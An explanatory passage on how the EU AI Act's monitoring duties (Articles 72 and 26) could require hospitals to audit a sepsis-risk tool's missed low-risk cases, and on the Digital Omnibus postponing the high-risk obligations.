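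The EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, and Article 26 requires organisations that use a system to monitor it according to the developer's instructions.

Neither article mentions checking patients whom the system rated as low-risk. A developer could collect data only on alerts, but it would then not know the tool's sensitivity in use. The link between the two articles could close this gap, because if the developer's instructions called for a random audit of unflagged patients, monitoring that followed those instructions would include the audit.

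The hospital is better placed than the developer to audit missed cases, because it holds both the scores and the later diagnoses, while the developer usually sees only what the hospital sends. The hospital would need to name one person to run the audit and another to pass the results to the wards, since busy ward staff will assume that somebody else is doing both.

The EU's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The date for a sepsis tool depends on whether the law treats it as a stand-alone system or as part of a product that EU safety rules already cover.
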